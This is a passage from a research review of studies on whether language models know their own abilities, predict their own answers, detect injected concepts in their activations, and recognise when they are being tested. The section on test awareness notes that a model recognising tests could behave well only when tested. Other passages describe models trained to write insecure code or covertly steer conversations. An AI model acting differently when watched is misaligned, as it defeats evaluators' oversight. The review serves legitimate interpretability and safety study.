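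The objection is that a shortcut can produce the same behaviour as a model of the rival until the situation changes. Xie and colleagues trained one model by rewarding it for good play. As the seeker in a hiding game, it averaged +38.3 points a match against a rival that repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss, but −8.6 against GPT-5.4. A seeker can also choose well despite a poor prediction, because it should search the left whether its rival has a 51 or a 99 per cent chance of hiding there.

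Cuzzolin's definition doesn't settle the matter. It sets no standard for how accurate or general a model must be, so even SEER's counters could qualify. Cuzzolin expects a theory of mind to explain behaviour as well as predict it, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that had no effect on its prediction.

The objection therefore applies more to the tests than to the idea of judging a system by its behaviour. Xie and colleagues recommend games in which a player that tracks its rival's beliefs would act differently from one that reacts to past moves and rewards. In matching pennies, for example, an experimenter could show the rival a false record of the last ten rounds and tell the model they had done so. A model that represented the rival's beliefs would predict the rival's response to the false record, whereas one that only counted the rival's past choices would carry on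 as before.

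## What language models know about their situation and behaviour, 2022 to 2026

A language model can make predictions about itself as well as about rivals. It may have correct information about which questions it can answer, how it tends to behave and whether someone is testing it, and it can state this information in ordinary English. But a correct statement about itself doesn't necessarily come from a self-model.

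### How a model trained on text can be right about itself

Some true statements that language models make about themselves only repeat what they learned in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, without inspecting its own design.

A model can also learn about itself from feedback on its outputs. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that correctly says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included many corrections to its multiplication, it could have learned of this weakness from them, and so could any other model trained on the same corrections.

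Training can store facts about a model's behaviour in its weights (the numbers that determine its output) even when the training data doesn't mention the model. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its answers, without including any questions about the model itself. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?"

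### What would show privileged access

A system has *privileged access* to facts about itself if an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks that access. A program that learns its own habits from a log of past games doesn't have it if its opponent has the same log. To test for privileged access, researchers can train a second model on the first model's behaviour and see which of them predicts that behaviour better.

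A test of introspection also has to rule out clues in the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study in which models received false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The original researchers used each model's internal activity to measure whether the false answer or the model's stored answer, Paris, was stronger. They sorted the results into three groups, and the models chose the right group 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the two names in each statement, such as "France" and "Rome", and these were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The models' success is therefore not evidence that they have privileged access to their own internal activity.

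### Knowing which questions it can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied whether models at the AI company Anthropic could predict which questions they would get right. They had each model answer every question in a trivia set 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the model's chance of knowing the answer. For example, 20 correct answers meant a chance of about two thirds. They then trained the model to estimate this chance from the question alone.

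The largest model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. When the researchers put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78 per cent, although they had trained the model only on questions without articles.

The table shows how often the largest model gave a higher estimate to a question it could usually answer than to one it usually couldn't. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

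| Type of question | After training on trivia | After training on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |
| Python programming | 69% | 88% |
| Mathematical word problems | 62% | 75% |

The model could therefore partly separate questions it could answer from those it couldn't, even for new types of question. But on new types it often misjudged its success rate by a wide margin, mostly by underestimating it.

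Kadavath and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own answers were true. This was harder than judging answers written by people, since a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. On questions with short answers, the models did better when they could compare several of their own attempts.

A model could estimate its chance of answering correctly just by recognizing hard questions. To check this, researchers compared two models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 46 per cent and B's was 41. On those that only B answered correctly, B's was 48 and A's was 41. The estimates therefore depended on which questions the particular model could answer, but only slightly.

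The researchers then trained each model to predict what the other knew. B was better than A at predicting B's knowledge, but the two were equally good at predicting A's.

Several later studies found that outside models could predict which questions a model would answer correctly about as well as classifiers that used the model's own internal activity. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a real difference between the two methods. In their tests, pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. Knowing only which questions one model would get right was therefore enough to predict the other's results with about 80 per cent accuracy.

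Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, classifiers that used a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5 per cent over those that used another model's. This held for all three models they compared, on all three sets of factual questions. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

This test puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage, because any sign that B will succeed now points to the wrong answer about A. But such signs could mislead the classifier only if B's activity contained information about B's own success, so the results still suggest that models have a small amount of privileged information about their factual memory. They don't show that a model can use this information when asked what it knows, because the classifiers read the models' activity directly.

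### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict what they would say. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the animal it would name next in a list. Asking for a property of the answer prevents the model from simply answering the original prompt. The models also had to respond immediately, without writing out any reasoning. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model to predict, the experiment worked as follows:

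1. The researchers recorded Llama's answers to many prompts.
2. They trained Llama to predict properties of these answers.
3. They trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama.
4. They asked both models to predict Llama's answers to kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training.

They then swapped the models' roles, so that a general difference in ability couldn't explain an advantage in both directions.

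| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Before the training, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

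In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour, and it also changed how the model answered other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. If the model had relied only on a stored description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers better.

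Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then work out that the second letter is "u". This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because the original prompt only requires the next word, not a prediction about the model.

The models' failures fit this explanation. They couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write or the tone of a film review, and writing either would take far more computation than producing a single word. A model also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

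If models simulate themselves, they have privileged access, because another model can't run the same computation. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could simulate itself without representing its own internal states. Researchers test for such representations more directly with concept injection, in which they add a known pattern to a model's internal activity and check whether the model detects it.

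### Comparing a model with its near twins

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o can predict it only because GPT-4o is a very different model. A near twin of Llama might predict it just as well, in which case the advantage would come from similarity. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that takes similarity into account.

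The researchers tested 21 open models, including versions of one model, OLMo 2, that differed only in the random numbers they started training with. For each pair of sentences that differed slightly in grammar, they measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce. They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access to its own internal state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin.

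Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities (at most 0.25), and about as well with those of very similar models. The result was similar when models chose the next word in a text, including in random sequences of words with no right answer.

The study differs from Binder and colleagues' in two ways that could explain the conflict. Its models were not trained to predict their own behaviour, and most of its questions were about English rather than the models themselves. A model can learn from grammar books that a sentence is incorrect and still be likely to write it. The results still show that a model's judgement of a sentence poorly predicts how likely it is to write it. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better.

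Naphade and colleagues compared models without any special training. One task was to predict a particular word in a coming answer, and another was to work out which of five similar questions had led to a given answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But the comparison doesn't control for similarity between models. Self-prediction scores averaged 64.2 per cent, below the overall averages of five of the ten models in the results table.

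They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions matched its later choices more closely than its immediate answers did. This could be knowledge of its own future behaviour, but the request may also have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in another model, Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention more widely over the text when asked for such a prediction.

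A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would combine the two earlier designs by training a near twin on a model's answers and comparing the twin's predictions with the model's own.

### Describing a behaviour it has learned

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, then asked them to describe that behaviour. One model, trained on computer code with security flaws, could describe the code it wrote as insecure, although nobody had taught it to do this.

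Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the work with open models and three behaviours:

- choosing risky gambles over smaller, certain rewards;
- writing insecure code;
- steering a conversation so that the other person says a secret word, without using the word or revealing the aim.

They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. They compared training that adjusted every layer of a model with a much smaller adjustment to a single layer. In a third version, they added one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity without retraining it.

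| Behaviour | All layers adjusted | One layer adjusted | Fixed pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The last column suggests a simple explanation. A pattern that makes a model favour risk could affect both its choices between gambles and its answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model would then answer correctly without needing to consult any record of its choices. Similarly, a pattern that makes the word "ring" more likely could affect both the model's conversation and its guess at the secret word.

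The patterns also didn't provide general self-knowledge. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the pattern for risky choices with questions about code, or the reverse, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers described the behaviour in question. They suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different subjects.

Song and colleagues offer another explanation for Betley's results. The text that models learn from may already link insecure code with people's admissions that they write it. Training a model on insecure code could then make the model more likely to produce such admissions.

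Dillon Plunkett and colleagues reduced this problem in 2025 by training models on arbitrary preferences. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the models learned to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions and could then report those weights accurately. Ordinary text is unlikely to link a random set of weights with a description of it. But the models may have stored the weights as facts during training instead of observing how they made each decision.

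A model can accurately describe a trained behaviour without privileged access to itself. Anyone who saw its training examples could work out that it had learned to take risks. Binder and colleagues therefore distinguish between facts that follow from training data and facts that a model can get only from its own internal states.

### Knowing that someone is testing it

A language model's situation includes which model it is, who is using it and whether the conversation is a test. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, uses several tasks to measure what models know about themselves and their situation.

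Binder and colleagues used it to test whether self-prediction training would help with this wider kind of knowledge. Their models improved at a task that involved predicting tokens, the pieces of text that language models produce, but not consistently at the others. The training also didn't clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves. Predicting the second letter of an answer therefore seems to be a narrow skill.

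Some models say during a test that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported that such statements became more frequent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

The rise could mean that the model became better at recognizing tests, or that it became more likely to mention them. A model may recognize a test without saying so, or call an ordinary request a test. To measure recognition, researchers would also need to know how often the model calls real requests tests, because a model that called every conversation a test would be right in every test without being able to tell tests from real use.

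Recognizing a test doesn't require privileged access either. Another model reading the same conversation could also notice an artificial story or an unlikely request. But noticing such clues would be enough to let a model behave well only when it is being tested.

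## Whether language models can observe their own internal states, 2025 to 2026

A model that recognizes from clues in the conversation that it is being tested is using evidence any reader has. To find out whether it can also observe its own processing, researchers ask whether its reports would change if the processing were different but the visible text were the same.

The answer depends partly on what counts as introspection. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a definition that requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report about it. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature. The temperature influenced the answer through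 its effect on the sentence.

Siyuan Song and three colleagues replied in the same year that anyone could have worked out the temperature from the sentence. When they asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and when they asked for a "factual" sentence, it usually reported a low one. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well. Song and colleagues argued that introspection requires privileged access, and that a causal link between the internal state and the report is not enough.

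Lindsey set four conditions for an introspective report:

- It is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- The model represents the state as a state of its own before reporting it.

The temperature report fails the third condition. The fourth is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "I am thinking about love" only because the push made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" doesn't by itself make a model answer yes.

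### Concept injection

A language model represents text at each layer as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered these numbers in nine Claude models and checked whether the models could detect the changes. A typical trial used the word "bread".

1. He asked the model to talk about bread and recorded its activations just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for other words. The remaining list of numbers, or vector, represents what is specific to bread.
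2. In a new conversation, he explained that researchers could inject thoughts into the model's activations and would do so on some trials.
3. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
4. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he added the bread vector to the activations at one layer.

The addition itself is simple arithmetic. With three numbers instead of thousands, and a strength of 2, it might look like this:

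```
new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector
(0.7, −0.2, 1.6) = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) + 2 × (0.1, 0.4, −0.2)
```

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model can read its own output. In one trial the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer.

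Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and the other models succeeded less often. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one. Some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did, often at a high rate.

To test whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether a model might claim a detection only so that it could talk about the injected concept, by telling Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

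In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected a vector for that word while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model's claim was false, but the visible text was the same with or without the injection, so the difference is good evidence that its answer depended on its earlier activations.

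Lindsey qualified his conclusions. Most trials failed, and models never encounter injected vectors in ordinary use. The mechanism could be shallow and specialized, and he did not directly show that the models met his fourth condition. He could verify that a model had detected and named a concept, but he could not verify its further remarks, such as that the thought felt intrusive. Minsky's point that a system's account of itself describes only its model of itself applies especially to these remarks.

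### Noticing a change and naming it

Lindsey's main score combined two abilities, noticing an injection and naming the injected concept. A model may not need introspection to name the concept, because adding a bread vector makes it more likely to write "bread". Two studies from March 2026 therefore measured the abilities separately in open models.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on his results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two much larger models with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

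| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | Claimed one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The ranges for Qwen and Llama show how much the results depended on the layer. These two models' rates exclude incoherent answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Gemma's. In all four rows, though, the models detected injections much more often than they could name them.

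The second row comes from an experiment on refusal. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches many models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma detected about six times as many injections. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that even when Qwen and Llama answered no, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, and later layers suppressed that signal.

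Post-training also seems to create the ability. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to notice an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested another model, OLMo, at its published stages of training. After OLMo had learned to imitate example answers, it claimed to notice an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After the next stage, which taught it to prefer the better of two answers, it did so 9.8 points more often when there was one. This preference training worked with every subject the researchers tried, but reversing the preferences removed the ability.

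Researchers traced how Gemma detects an injected concept vector to two groups of internal features. Features in the first group respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger, and they switch off features in the second group, called gates. The gates make the model answer no by default when asked whether it detects an injection. Different concepts activate different features in the first group, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

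Gemma's detections can't all come from concept vectors that happen to push it along a single direction towards answering "yes". If they did, a vector that triggered detection would not do so when reversed. The researchers tested this by taking pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injecting the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

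### Three in four wrong guesses were "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald found that the models' wrong guesses didn't resemble the injected concept, as they should have if the models could observe what had changed. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 per cent. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

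Three further experiments separated noticing from naming:

- The researchers made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, before asking the question. In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points, but noticing by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. It noticed about as many injections as before, but mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
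- They measured how long Qwen took to name a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only when the continuing injection pushes them towards the word. Another group had found that traces of an injected concept remain in a model after the injection ends, so the model might still be able to look the concept up. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace can persist without the model being able to introspect on it. Their evidence is strong for Qwen, but they couldn't test the Claude models, which named the right concept more often.

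Some of the controls also cast doubt on whether Qwen notices injections. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent answers, it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so some of the effect remains, but part of the measured detection rate may come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

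### An unusual prompt looks like an injection

Singh and colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that Lindsey's experiment can't show whether a model detects that someone altered its activations or only that something is unusual. Both were always true together in his trials, so a model that could detect only the second would get the same score.

They therefore added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed Lindsey's original test with few false alarms, now often classified the unusual prompt as an injected thought.

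That mistake might have occurred because the only other option was to say that nothing had happened. The researchers then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text, and neither. Llama did about as well as guessing and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose neither. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed.

More fundamentally, Singh and colleagues argue that no accuracy score could establish introspection in the strong sense. A programmer could add a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be accurate, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would work like a smoke alarm, which responds to smoke without representing anything about the house. They compare real introspection to reflection in 3-Lisp, where a program can inspect its own values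 as well as use them.

The circuit in Gemma doesn't refute this argument. It is more elaborate than a single threshold, and it shows that the detection is no accident, but an alarm could also have features that respond to a disturbance and switch off a default "no".

Lindsey had run one experiment that bears on whether models confuse injected concepts with text. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All his models could do both well above chance, so the injection had not simply become part of the text they read. This only partly addresses the problem, because the models never had to say where the word had come from, and the injection could have just made them more likely to say it.

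Another reply is to accept that the model notices only that something is unusual, and still call that introspection. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to an influential 1977 theory of human introspection, in which people notice something unusual in their thinking and then make up an account of what it was. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition of introspection, and they acknowledge that Lindsey never claimed that much. They also accept that failing the three-way test doesn't prove that a model lacks introspection, because a system could represent what is in its own state without knowing how it got there.

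### Changing an internal state on request

If models can observe their activations, they might also learn to control them. In one experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about aquariums. Their activations moved towards the aquarium vector in both cases, but more strongly when he told them to think about aquariums. However, the prompt named the target, so the models didn't have to find out anything about themselves.

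Li Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could predict and control measurements of their own activations. Many of these measurements tracked something visible in the text, such as whether a sentence described a moral act. When Singh and colleagues removed that connection, the models' predictions became little better than always giving the most common answer.

Aoki and colleagues redesigned the control task to hide the target. A model had to output the same sentence 50 times. After each turn it received a score from 0 to 100, which a simple classifier calculated from its activations, for example by estimating how positive in tone they were. The researchers told the model to maximize the score but didn't tell it what the score measured. One group of sessions rewarded activations that looked more positive, a second rewarded more negative ones, and a third gave random scores. If the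 model could control its activations, those in the first two groups would diverge.

The researchers compared the final turns of these two groups in 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, and found a statistically significant difference in the right direction in 45. But 19 of these came from one small model, Qwen3 8B, and all the differences were small compared with the ordinary variation between sentences. For sentiment at the middle layer, activations became more positive under all three kinds of score, including the random one.

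The test is harder than detecting an injection because the model can already infer from a changing score that something about its last attempt was different, and has to work out what. Aoki and colleagues note that success would have been evidence for the ability, but failure doesn't rule it out.

### Training models to report facts that researchers can check

Geiping avoided the dispute about what introspection is by choosing questions about a model's internals that have definite answers. Many recent models contain groups of small networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. In October 2026 he trained models to answer questions such as which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". A random guess among the 256 experts in a layer would be right once in 256 tries.

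The training always used the model's current routing, because old answers could have taught the model to guess from the text. Models learned to report their routing, the probabilities of possible next words, and several other internal quantities, but not the leading expert's share of the routing weight. Training also changed the routing, and the reports followed the new routing.

A given text nearly always leads to the same expert, so a model's correct answer might still come from the text alone. Geiping found a few cases where tiny rounding differences sent the same text to different experts. The model named one of the two candidates, but its answer matched the expert it had used no more often than chance. When he forced changes in the routing, reports were better than chance, except when he replaced the leading expert with a random one. The reports therefore depend on internal states to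 some extent, but the model failed the test in which only the internal state differed.

Geiping doesn't require the model to have a separate mechanism that monitors its routing. He argues that telling such a mechanism apart from an ordinary parallel process would be as hard as answering the original question about introspection.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

People usually want to know why a model made a particular choice, and injected vectors and routing are far from that question. The 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, in which models reported randomly chosen weights, comes closer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models.

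They trained each model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. A character might choose between hotels with five features, such as noise and room size. Each feature has a hidden weight between −100 and 100, and the right choice is the option with the higher total:

```
score = sum of [ weight × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) ]
```

Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and room size a weight of 40, and ignores everything else. Hotel A is 20% of the way up the noise range and 30% of the way up the size range, so it scores −20 + 12 = −8. Hotel B is at 60% for noise and 90% for size, so it scores −60 + 36 = −24. The character should therefore choose A. The model receives only the hotels and the right answers, not the weights.

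The researchers then worked out from the model's choices which weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked it to state those weights, which it had not been trained to do.

Qwen3 32B made good decisions much earlier than it gave accurate reports. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Training steps | Choices matched the hidden weights | Reports matched the choices |
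|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices but not to report the new weights. In two of them, the reports tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

An accurate report may still come from a stored fact. Singh and colleagues note that the 2025 paper itself raised this possibility. Training might have produced two separate records of the same preferences, one that drives the choices and one that supplies the reports. Damaging the first would then change the choices but not the reports.

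### Whether a decision and a report share a computation

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues proposed examining a model's internals to test whether its reports depend on what drives its decisions. If they do, the same parts of the network should matter for both.

The researchers first compared the two stages of Qwen3 32B by removing the newly trained weights layer by layer. In the later stage, whose reports were accurate, the preferences were located five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that a model can describe its preferences only if they appear early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use them. An experiment with the 14B model supports this. The model couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

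Next the researchers made 32 pairs of models. The two models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data and made equally good choices, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to the model's decisions and, separately, to its reports. They then compared the two patterns using a measure on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

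The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both reports and decisions. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reports and layer 49 for decisions.

These figures are estimates, so the researchers also switched parts on and off. They activated only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model performed the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

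The method compares a model's two patterns without using the content of its reports, so in principle it could apply to claims that nobody can check, but it isn't ready for that use. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score is only weak evidence against a particular model. The researchers suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might arrive at its correct reports by a separate route. The preferences were also much simpler than most real motives. Every accurate reporter was built on the later version of Qwen and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so longer training could account for some of the difference in similarity.

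The results are evidence against separate records for making choices and describing them, at least for the accurate reporters as a group. They don't show that a model observes its decisions as it makes them. The model was asked for the weights in a conversation where it had made no choice, so there was no decision to observe. A single stored set of preferences, used for both choosing and describing, would produce the same results.
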